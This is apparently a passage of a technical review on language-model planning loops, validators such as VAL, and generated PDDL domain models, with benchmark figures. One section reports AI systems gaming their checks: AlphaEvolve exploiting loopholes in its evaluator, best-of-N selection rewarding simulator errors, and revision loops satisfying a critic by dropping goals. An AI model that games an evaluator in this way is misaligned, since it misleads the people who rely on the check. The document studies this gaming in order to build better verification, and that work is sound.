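Using a model's judgment is much less risky when it doesn't have to be right every time. *SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses its critic this way. It gives one language model three roles inside a tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations and returns to the promising ones. The planner proposes the next action, the simulator predicts what would happen, and the critic scores how sensible the action is as a strategy. The search combines this score with a basic validity measure to choose where to look next.

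The tests involved choosing and ordering software tools for everyday requests and for machine-learning tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, SPIRAL got 98.4% of the everyday requests and 97.4% of the machine-learning tasks right. The critic's scores helped, since the results fell to 88.3% and 89.1% when every action got the same score. A wrong score wastes some search, but later steps can make up for it. SPIRAL doesn't guarantee that the plan it returns will work, because the simulator is the same language model, and a plan that works in simulation may fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured task success, and their main results don't include how often the critic was wrong about an action.

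Both sides accept using a language model to judge style and preference, which is the job of the soft critics in LLM-Modulo. Two travellers may disagree about whether an itinerary is too touristy, and no program can settle it. Stechly and colleagues left tasks like creative writing out of their experiments because such tasks have no formal notion of correctness to score a critique against. Kambhampati considers language models a rich source of approximate knowledge about what users want, provided that people check and refine it.

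Kambhampati points out that when nobody can write a sound verifier, as with improving an essay, it is easy to assume wrongly that a language model is as good a critic as any. You can still ask the person who wanted the plan to judge it. If a soft critic wrongly calls a museum too touristy, the traveller can put it back, and the hard critics can check the new itinerary against the budget and the opening hours.

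## What do a validator's mistakes do to the loop?

A checking program can also be wrong, because it has a bug or covers only some of the rules. *Veritas* (2026) gives two examples from customer-service tasks for which language models wrote the checking programs. One program falsely accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database recorded no identity check. Another falsely rejected a correct booking with one free bag. Most of these programs' errors were false rejections, though false acceptances do more damage in a loop.

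### How many accepted plans are right?

Suppose that each candidate plan for a problem is right with chance *p*. The validator passes a wrong plan with chance *a* and refuses a right one with chance *b*. Of all the candidates, a fraction *p*(1 − *b*) are right and pass, while a fraction (1 − *p*)*a* are wrong and pass. The share of accepted plans that are right is therefore

*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

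A sound validator never accepts a wrong plan (*a* = 0), so every plan it accepts is right, however bad the planner is. If *a* is above zero, the share of accepted plans that are right also depends on *p*, the share of the planner's candidates that are right. Suppose a validator accepts 5% of wrong plans (*a* = 5%) and rejects no right ones (*b* = 0). If *p* is 40%, 1,000 candidates include 400 right plans, which all pass, and 600 wrong ones, of which 30 pass, so 93% of the accepted plans are right. If *p* is 4%, 40 right plans and 48 wrong ones pass, so only 45% of the accepted plans are right.

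More attempts at the same problem don't change this share if the attempts are independent, because the first candidate to pass comes from the same mixture of right and wrong plans as all the others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calls the share a "precision ceiling" and proves that the chance of returning a right answer approaches it as the attempts increase but never exceeds it.

| Chance that a candidate is right | Attempts | Returns a right plan | Returns a wrong plan | Returns nothing |
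|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 40% | 3% | 57% |
| 40% | 10 | 93% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 1 | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| 4% | 10 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 4% | 50 | 45% | 54% | 1% |

On the hard problem, extra attempts produce more wrong plans than right ones. A validator that passes some wrong plans therefore protects you least on the hardest problems, where you need it most. To get back to 93% on the hard problem, it would have to pass only about 0.3% of wrong plans instead of 5%.

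False rejections have less effect on the share. If the validator also rejected half of all correct plans, the 93% would fall to 87%. The main effect of false rejections is to waste attempts, which matters when few are available. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI agent that repaired real software succeeded on 32.5% of tasks with a single attempt and no check. Adding a language-model check cut this to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's method for choosing the settings used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more.

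Over a whole set of problems, the share of accepted plans that are right does change from one attempt to the next. Suppose half the problems are like the easy one above and half like the hard one. Of the plans accepted on the first attempt, 85% are right. By the tenth attempt nearly all the remaining problems are hard, and only 49% of the newly accepted plans are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check, they found more wrong ones among problems that had needed many attempts. Acceptance on the first attempt is better evidence than acceptance on the tenth, so a loop should probably report the attempt number with the plan it returns.

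### Programs that pass incomplete tests

The best-known measurements of this effect come from code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmarks' original tests acted as the validator, and much larger test sets then showed which of the passing programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program returned them with everything after the decimal point cut off, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

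Programs that passed the validator were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match the accuracy that GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, reached on a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and finding nothing scored 0. Even with no penalty for computing time, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a four-point penalty for a mistake, it was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With a large enough penalty, it was zero.

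When a model tries again after each rejection, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls with each attempt. Stroebl and colleagues give approximate figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It writes correct programs 87% of the time on easy tasks, which are 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass all its correct programs and a quarter of its wrong ones. At these rates, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses *C* points, accepting a program raises the expected score only when its chance of being correct is above *C*/(1 + *C*), which later attempts may not reach.

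| Cost of a mistake | Share that must be right | Attempts worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 |

With more attempts, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Many more attempts were therefore worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

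The same arithmetic applies to planning whenever a check is incomplete. Stroebl and colleagues list the travel-planning critics of Gundawar and colleagues among the imperfect verifiers. VAL is more like the proof checkers they also list, though it can still accept bad plans if the domain model is wrong.

Iyengar reanalysed the programs from Stroebl and colleagues and found that the tests' error rate depends on which model wrote the program. On HumanEval, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the two studies measured different things. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, probably because they are nearly right, but it writes far fewer of them. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% (invented figures), then 88% of Vicuna-7B's passing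 programs and 95% of GPT-4o's would be correct. A false-acceptance rate measured with last year's model may be much too low for this year's.

Adding more checks of the same kind may not help either. Iyengar looked at eight language models that judged answers to maths problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of correct ones from 93% to 96%, which barely changed the final results. On difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the majority vote improved the results by up to 4.8 points.

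*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when math solutions were checked by comparing final answers. People read solutions whose final answer was correct and marked those with faulty reasoning. Accuracy was lower by the human marks than by the automatic marks at every number of attempts, and a larger share of the "correct" solutions was faulty on harder problems. Accuracy by the human marks still generally rose with more attempts, but by less than the automatic marks suggested. The study used small sets of problems and left out models trained for long reasoning.

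The comparison with planning is only partial. Faulty reasoning invalidates a mathematical solution even if the answer is right, but a valid plan still works if the model reached it through bad reasoning.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

How useful an imperfect check is depends on what happens after it makes a mistake. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested AI agents on simulated customer service tasks for a shop, such as changing orders and arranging returns. An agent harness is the software around a language model that gives it plans, tools and checks. One version of the harness sent the model that had done the work a final prompt asking whether the task was complete. The prompt contained at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and the model couldn't look at the database.

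The benchmark's hidden scoring marked 137 episodes invalid and 92 correct. The final check rejected 83 of the invalid ones (61%) and withheld 16 of the correct ones (17%). Wrong results that the system accepted fell from 57% of all episodes to 21%. That is a large drop for such a crude check, but only about 60% of the accepted results were correct, compared with about 40% without the check. In a small pilot with airline tasks, the check again rejected 61% of invalid episodes but withheld 7 of the 17 correct ones.

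The check ran after the shop agents had acted, so a rejection could not undo a refund or a cancellation. The agents also had no chance to repair rejected work. A plan validator, by contrast, can reject a plan before anyone carries it out.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the value of the check as the value of any extra successes, plus the losses avoided by preventing wrong acceptances, minus the extra running cost. They compared the check with a handwritten plan given to the agent for each task, and with a full set of aids that included the check, the plan, memory, repairs and control over tool use. The table shows the average gain per episode over an unaided agent, on tasks that involve changes such as refunds and cancellations.

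| Addition | If a wrong acceptance costs $2 | If it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten plan | $1.97 | $35.13 |
| Final check | $1.53 | $97.31 |
| Full set of aids | $0.55 | $99.20 |

Helping the agent succeed matters more than catching mistakes, unless the mistakes do serious harm. When they do, the check alone achieves nearly as much as the full set at a twelfth of the extra running cost.

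These figures overstate the check's value because they leave out the loss from correct results it withholds, which were about 7% of all the shop episodes. If a success is worth $20 and a withheld success is worth nothing, that loss is about $1.40 per episode. The check saves only about $0.97 per episode if each mistake costs $2. If each mistake costs $200, the loss from withheld results hardly matters.

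A leaky check also becomes useless when the stakes are high enough. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for AI agents deciding whether to rely on something they stored earlier, and the argument carries over to plans. Suppose that doing nothing costs $10 and carrying out a right plan costs nothing. In the easy example above, 7% of accepted plans are wrong, so acting on one makes sense only if a wrong plan costs less than about $143. Above that, doing nothing is better even when a plan passes, so the check isn't worth paying for. In the hard example, where 55% of accepted plans are wrong, the limit is about $18. Above these limits, you need a better check or a different way to decide.

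### When the search finds the gaps

All the calculations so far treat the validator's errors as random, so that a wrong plan has the same chance of passing in every round. This assumption may fail when the loop sends objections back to the model, because the model then revises its plan in response to them.

In a task where the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, the critic might test only whether each meeting can take place. If it rejects a plan because you can't reach Ann by three o'clock, the easiest revision is to drop Ann. After a few such rejections, the schedule may pass with one friend left. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the feedback leads the model towards any plan that satisfies the critic. In the formula, *a* rises from round to round. If it goes from 5% to 20% on the hard problem, the share of accepted plans that are right falls from 45% to 17%.

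Choosing among many candidates can have a similar effect even when the model never sees an objection. If a program scores the candidates and the loop keeps the highest-scoring one, the loop favors candidates whose scores are too high, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more strongly on an imperfect score must eventually lower true quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three ways a system can come to exploit its evaluator: training, selection among outputs, and revised prompts. The last two can occur in a planning loop at run time. In one example from training, a travel-planning model in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) learned to give the same response to every request.

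The clearest recent experiment closely related to planning is in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements for a simulated robot. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot made the highest-scoring movement. Khattar and colleagues then deliberately added errors to the predictions, such as random noise of about 10 cm in the positions of objects.

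To isolate the effect of these errors, they applied a rule that considered only movements the simulator predicted to be safe, so any unsafe movement it picked was one the simulator had missed. The rule picked 95 unsafe movements with five candidates per decision and 161 with 75 candidates. Part of the rise may come from 268 decisions that the first count left out because none of the five candidates looked safe. Still, a larger pool gave the rule more chances to find a movement that looked safe and scored well but wasn't safe.

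Across all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% with a faulty simulator, and to 4.5% with an accurate one. The simulator's errors therefore removed most of the benefit of searching. On some tasks, more search increased violations. When the robot had to place a banana, they rose from 4 runs in 10 to 8 in 10 as the candidates increased from 5 to 50, though Khattar and colleagues chose such examples after seeing the results. They also cite a 2026 study by Bakshi and Bose in which searching for plans that scored highly under a rule learned from human preferences reduced a planner's true performance by up to 76%.

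These experiments did not send objections back to a language model. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, comes closer to doing so. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones go into later prompts, much as in Mind Evolution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some arose when the evaluator had to check that a quantity was positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points, so it could be negative between them. A plan validator that checked a robot's battery only at the start and end of each action could similarly miss a violation in the middle.

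People who used AlphaEvolve described similar trouble in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). In one case, the system defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Before each experiment, a language model reviewed it for known loopholes and caught many common ones, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

Nobody appears to have documented this at run time in a loop of planner and validator. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the usual experiments couldn't detect it. Gundawar and colleagues used TravelPlanner's own constraints as critics, so a plan that exploited a gap in those constraints would pass the loop and also count as a success on the benchmark. Stroebl and colleagues could detect wrongly accepted programs only because they had a second, larger set of tests that the loop never used. A similar experiment for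 plans would keep a fuller check outside the loop and compare plans accepted in the first round with plans accepted in the tenth, with and without the validator's objections in the prompt.

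## Where does the validator's model come from, and can the language model help to write it?

Even a validator with no bugs can approve a plan that fails. VAL checks a plan against the domain model it receives. If whoever wrote that model left out a precondition, an effect or something people care about, VAL can't detect the omission. Writing a domain model is slow and requires an expert, so researchers increasingly give part of the work to the language model.

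### One missing precondition

In the three-block puzzle, C starts on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C. Suppose the author of the domain file forgot one precondition of "pick up": that the block must be clear. VAL rejected the first draft of the earlier worked example at step 1, but with the faulty file it accepts the same four steps:

| Step | Preconditions in the faulty file | State afterwards |
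|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A, B on table; B, C clear; hand empty |
| 1. pick-up A | A on table, hand empty | holding A; C on A; B on table; B, C clear |
| 2. stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B; C on A; B on table; A, C clear; hand empty |
| 3. pick-up B | B on table, hand empty | holding B; A on B; C on A; A, C clear |
| 4. stack B on C | holding B, C clear | A on B; B on C; C on A; A, B clear; hand empty |

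The last state contains both goal facts. It also contains "C on A", which no step removed, so the three blocks rest on each other in a circle and none touches the table. VAL has applied the rules correctly, but the rules allow a physically impossible state.

A better search doesn't help here. The correct plan has six steps, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would return the impossible four-step one.

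A missing effect can cause the same problem. If "stack" doesn't record that the lower block is no longer clear, VAL accepts the second draft from the earlier example. An unnecessary precondition instead makes VAL reject plans that would work. This error is easier to notice because the loop starts to fail on problems that people know how to solve.

### Drafting the domain file

Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write domain models in PDDL, one action at a time. VAL caught syntax errors, and people caught factual ones, such as missing effects. The drafts covered 41 actions with more than 400 literals (a literal is one fact, or its negation, in a precondition or effect). Planners used the corrected models to solve 48 tasks. Because people helped find the errors, the result doesn't show that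 the uncorrected drafts would have been good enough.

Kambhampati and colleagues compare this arrangement to the expert systems of earlier decades, with the language model in place of the "knowledge engineer", the specialist who wrote down what human experts knew.

Newer language models still make many of the same errors. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, tested nine models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on about 100 domains. Each model received English descriptions of the facts and actions, and up to three rounds of corrections from a syntax checker. With the two methods that built the file one action at a time, about 93% of the files eventually passed the checker. But the preconditions matched those in the reference files with an average F1 score of only about 64%, compared with 70% for effects.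 F1 penalises both missing and surplus items. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two files can express the same rule differently.

Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that preconditions are harder because people tend to say what an action does and leave out when it is possible. For example, people say that a robot arm lifts a block, but seldom add that the block must have nothing on top of it. When Tantakoun and colleagues raised the limit on rounds of correction, the overall quality of the files got worse.

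### Critics written as code

For travel planning, the rules are ordinary code, which language models write well. Gundawar and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the purpose of each critic, the format of an itinerary and a list of the available data and functions. It wrote eight critics, which checked the room type, cuisine, budget and transport, and whether the itinerary was valid, had complete information, and varied its restaurants and attractions. After small fixes to syntax and function calls, the critics matched the benchmark's own. A compiler could have prompted many of those fixes automatically.

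This is a good result for a model from 2024, but GPT-4-Turbo didn't have to discover the rules. The prompt for the budget critic listed the costs to add up (transport, three meals and accommodation) and the need to account for the number of travellers. The data give each room a price and a maximum occupancy, but the prompt didn't specify whether three people sharing a $100 room pay $100 or $300. A critic that charged $300 when the price was per room would reject trips the travellers could afford. The researchers could find such errors because the benchmark already had a budget critic to compare with, which a new task wouldn't have. In their later scheduling study, Gundawar and colleagues ran the loop with the benchmark's code, so the study's scores don't show how well a loop works with generated critics.

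### Loops that revise the formal model

In several newer systems, the language model writes PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. When something goes wrong, the language model revises the PDDL and the planner runs again.

The framework that La Malfa and colleagues published in December 2025 starts from a request in English. A language model called the orchestrator turns the request into a structured summary, and then into a PDDL domain file and problem file. A planner such as Fast Downward looks for a plan. The orchestrator reads the error logs from the planner and VAL, then chooses an agent, which is a language model with a specialised prompt, to revise the files. One agent repairs syntax, another checks timing, and a third looks for constraints in the request that are missing from the files. The orchestrator can also write a new prompt for the situation. This loop could run for at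 most four rounds.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems per task. GPT-5-mini judged the final plans against reference answers.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the loop | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
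| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The loop helped GPT-5.4 a great deal on the four classical tasks but made almost no difference on the others. It can also lower scores. On hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes along corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 78% to 20% when it had to use PDDL.

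Calling a large model to choose each agent is expensive. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to make the choice, using runs that ended with VAL accepting a plan. Their system, HALO, chooses among 21 agents and uses fixed rules for three obvious cases, such as calling the syntax agent after a syntax error. Orchestration cost $0.004 per task, compared with about $0.18 to $0.22 for GPT-5-mini. HALO's reported success rate on PlanBench was 94.9%, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5-mini and 97.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the three scheduling tasks, the rates were 88.8%, 51.5% and 91.7%, respectively.

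In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the domain file and had the language model write only the problem file, which contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. If the file has an error or the planner finds no plan, the model makes small edits for up to five rounds. The test set had 1,000 problems from 13 domains. The table shows how often the planner succeeded on the files.

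| Model | Untrained | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the improvement in the first three models. Repair added between 0.6 and 3.7 points. For GPT-OSS 20B, fine-tuning lowered the score and repair only recovered the loss.

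In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), the language model has much more to work out. It receives a description of the task and the names of the actions and their parameters, but it has to invent the facts, preconditions and effects itself. It works like a coding agent, choosing at each step whether to edit the files, check syntax, run a planner or request a review of the resulting plan. The test had 106 problems from four domains, and a separate simulator ran the final plans. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems. Asking the same model directly for a plan solved 74.5%, and using it in NL2Plan, an earlier system with a fixed sequence of steps, solved 45.3%. Each configuration ran only once.

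### When the plan and the test share a mistake

If one language model writes both the plan and the rules for checking it, a single misunderstanding can affect both, as in self-critique, even though VAL does the checking. Using a classical planner to find the plan doesn't solve this, because the planner works from the same faulty specification. It can show that the specification has a solution, but not that the specification matches what the user meant.

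PDDLCoder's simulator makes the difference measurable. The table counts the problems for which the generated PDDL led to a plan, and those for which the plan also worked in the simulator.

| Language model | PDDL led to a plan | Plan worked | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 104 | 95 | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77 | 56 | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96 | 65 | 68% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 60 | 11 | 18% |
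| GLM 4.7 Flash | 23 | 1 | 4% |

A few of these failures may come from translating plans into the simulator's action names, a step that succeeded for 98.1% of correct plans. Even so, solvability was good evidence of a correct specification only with the strongest model.

In one of the four domains, the language models often made almost exactly the same mistake as in the faulty Blocksworld file. A robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, and the description doesn't say that a ring can't move while another lies on top of it. The models often left out that precondition. PDDLCoder's review tool can catch the omission because the reviewer reads the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the reviewer raised the number of solved ring problems from 12 to 28 out of 30, and the total across all domains from 73 to 95 out of 106. It also more than doubled the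 amount of text the system generated.

A loop that revises PDDL until a planner succeeds can also make the problem easier than the real one. Jiang and colleagues describe a Logistics problem in which the generated file left out the connection between two locations, so the truck couldn't move. The repair added the missing connection, but the planner would also have found a plan if the language model had invented a road that doesn't exist.

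The instructions for HALO's agents, many of which come from La Malfa and colleagues' code, suggest that such shortcuts do occur. Under one prompt, the agent must remove "pay shortfall" actions and optional penalties, which let a plan break a limit and settle the difference afterwards. Presumably earlier drafts contained them. Other instructions could introduce errors. An agent that adds facts to the starting state might guess wrong. Under another prompt, the agent must treat phrases such as "would rather not" as hard constraints, so a request with a mild preference could become a problem with no solution.

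The circularity also affects how to read HALO's scores. Mangannavar and colleagues count a run as a success if VAL accepts the plan under the PDDL that HALO itself generated. Their baseline figures for PlanBench and the scheduling tasks are identical to the averages reported by La Malfa and colleagues, who scored plans by comparing them with reference answers. If the baselines were carried over, HALO's 37-point lead over GPT-5-mini on scheduling is a gap between scores measured in different ways.

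Trip planning could explain a good part of that lead. GPT-5-mini solved only 8% of those problems in La Malfa and colleagues' tests. They attribute the low scores partly to how it counts travel days. It counts them only toward the stay in the departure city, while the benchmark counts them toward the stays in both cities. They call the benchmark's rule ambiguous, but the request for the 25-day European trip described earlier implies it, because the stays fit only if travel days count in both cities. If the language model writes PDDL that miscounts travel days but also loosens the lengths of the stays or of the trip, VAL can still accept the resulting plan.

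### Ways to catch the mistake

Human review is the oldest remedy, and it worked for Guan and colleagues, but missing conditions are the hardest errors to spot. Translated into English, the faulty rule reads "you can pick up a block if it is on the table and your hand is empty", which sounds sensible even though it omits the condition that nothing is on top of the block. Reviewers would probably do better if they also saw a few plans produced from the file, since "pick up A" looks wrong to anyone who can see C on top of it. Long files are also harder to review, because a tired reviewer can easily miss one literal among hundreds.

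Another approach is to keep some plans with known results and run them through the new domain model. Plans that work can't reveal a missing precondition, because removing a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid. The correct six-step plan, for example, still passes the faulty Blocksworld file. To find a missing precondition you need plans that should fail, such as the first draft, and someone has to think of them. Working plans are useful for finding the opposite error, a model that is too strict.

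A simulator can supply both kinds of example without anyone listing them in advance. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Generation and Planning*, Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024) let a language model refine its PDDL using feedback from the environment, with no human corrections. The feedback included a score based on whether random sequences of actions could run. The method solved 66% of tasks on average, while GPT-4 planning alone solved 29%. But it solved none of the problems in two further domains, one about robots painting floor tiles and one about making sandwiches for children. La Malfa and colleagues' framework, using GPT-4o, later solved 43.7% of the floor problems but none of the sandwich problems.

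Kambhampati and colleagues point out that "someone has to write that simulator too". PDDLCoder's simulator, for instance, runs on its own PDDL files. It can show that a generated domain model disagrees with the reference model, but if both models omit the same fact about the world, the plan passes. The final test of a plan for a physical robot therefore has to involve the robot.

If there is no simulator, two authors can write the domain model separately from the same description, and plans made with each file can be checked against the other. If only one of the two Blocksworld files lacks the "clear" precondition, the four-step plan passes with one file and fails with the other. This reveals the disagreement without anyone knowing beforehand which precondition is missing, but someone still has to decide which file is right. The method fails when both authors leave out the same thing, which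 is likely if they are similar language models reading a description that doesn't mention it. PDDLCoder's reviewer is a partial version of this idea because it interprets the description independently of the PDDL but uses the same language model. When that model was Gemma 4 31B, the reviewer often failed to point out problems, and 31 plans that didn't work got through.

These remedies cover different errors, so combining them makes sense. A person can review the rules and supply some plans that should fail, and a simulator can then search for cases the person didn't think of.

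### Two checks from the scheduling benchmarks

People also make mistakes of this kind when they write checks by hand. Gundawar and colleagues used a calendar task in which the goal is to find a meeting time that suits everyone. The benchmark's evaluator compared each answer with a single reference time, although some problems had several valid times. Gundawar and colleagues noticed this and changed the evaluator to accept any valid time. If the loop had used the original evaluator as its critic, it would have rejected valid times and prompted the language model to look for others.

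Their own critic for the task may be too lenient. By their description, it checks only whether the proposed time clashes with anyone's schedule. In one example problem, Roger, Karen and Dorothy need to meet for half an hour on Monday at the earliest time they are all available. They are all free at 11:00, at 12:00 and from 13:00 to 14:00. Only 11:00 satisfies the request, but a critic that checks only for clashes would also accept 12:00.

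The meeting task has a larger gap of the same kind, since its critic doesn't check how many friends a plan includes. In a printed example, GPT-4o-mini planned to meet all four friends but scheduled Ashley for 9:25, five minutes before she was available, and the critic reported that meeting as invalid. Waiting five minutes would fix the schedule without affecting the later meetings, because there was already a long wait before the next one. Dropping Ashley would also satisfy the critic. The new prompt repeats the goal of meeting as many friends as possible, but nothing in the loop enforces it.

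It is unclear how much this affected the scores, because Gundawar and colleagues don't report how many accepted schedules included fewer meetings than possible. After ten rounds, the success rate rose from 32.8% to 51.9% for GPT-4o-mini, from 49.1% to 59.8% for GPT-4o and from 57.1% to 69.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a success required the maximum number of meetings, the failures include an unknown number of schedules that the critic accepted. If a schedule only had to pass the critic, these rates overstate how often the loop produced a schedule with the most meetings possible.

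A stricter critic would be easy to write for this task. With at most ten friends, there are fewer than ten million ways to choose and order some of them, and a program can try every one to find the largest possible number of meetings. But the same program would also find the best schedule, so the language model would not be needed.

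## How much do the loops add, now that models plan well without them?

In 2023 and 2024, language models planned badly on their own, so a loop with a good validator could help a lot. GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 Blocksworld problems without help. Kambhampati and colleagues report that with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, it solved 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because it rarely came up with a plausible plan there. Newer models solve most small problems of this kind on the first attempt, so a loop adds little. They still fail on many larger problems and on problems with confusing names.

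### Ten rounds in 2024

The scheduling study by Gundawar and colleagues has the fullest set of early results. Each cell shows the success rate for a single attempt and then for a loop of up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
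| Meeting planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The largest gain was GPT-4o's on trip planning. Its first attempts were worse than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that GPT-4o kept making one particular mistake about the rules, the kind a critic can correct just by pointing it out. But the gain came almost entirely from the shorter trips. On the 200 requests with ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 correct plans to 6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8 to 15. The loop helped more with the hardest problems in the other tasks. With ten friends to meet, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 11 correct schedules out of 100 to 32.

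The travel scores were low partly because the loop was simple, so GPT-4o's 23.9% is a poor guide to the best a loop could do with that model. *TriFlow* (2025), also using GPT-4o, reports 91.1% on the same 180 TravelPlanner requests. Its system has separate phases for retrieving information, planning and refining the plan, with at most eight rounds of refinement. Mind Evolution had reached 95.6% with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

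Newer models have since outscored these loops without any help. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 98% on trip planning, 84% on meeting planning and 93% on calendar scheduling, all higher than the best loop in the table. Those tests used only 50 problems per task and a different grading method, so the calendar difference may not be meaningful. But these factors would not easily explain the gap in trip planning, where the best loop scored 47%.

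Progress is uneven, however. GPT-5.4 on its own scored only 5% on trip planning. A critic that explained how the benchmark counts travel days might fix this quickly, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, but La Malfa and colleagues didn't test one.

### 360 new tasks

The scheduling benchmarks are small puzzles by the standards of automated planning. Corrêa and colleagues wanted a harder test with tasks the models couldn't have seen in training, so they generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In one domain, an elevator delivers up to 470 passengers. In another, planetary rovers collect samples and send back data.

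Each language model got one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked the answers. Three classical planners tried the same tasks, each with 30 minutes, one processor core and 8 GiB of memory per task. The language models had no such time limit, but their providers cap the length of an answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

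| System | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar are strong baselines, since each won a track of the 2023 competition. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out less than four months apart, in April and August 2025.

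Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small for a single run, and the two planners differ much more within individual domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the rover tasks, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Running both on every task and keeping any plan that passed VAL would have solved at least 279 of the 360.

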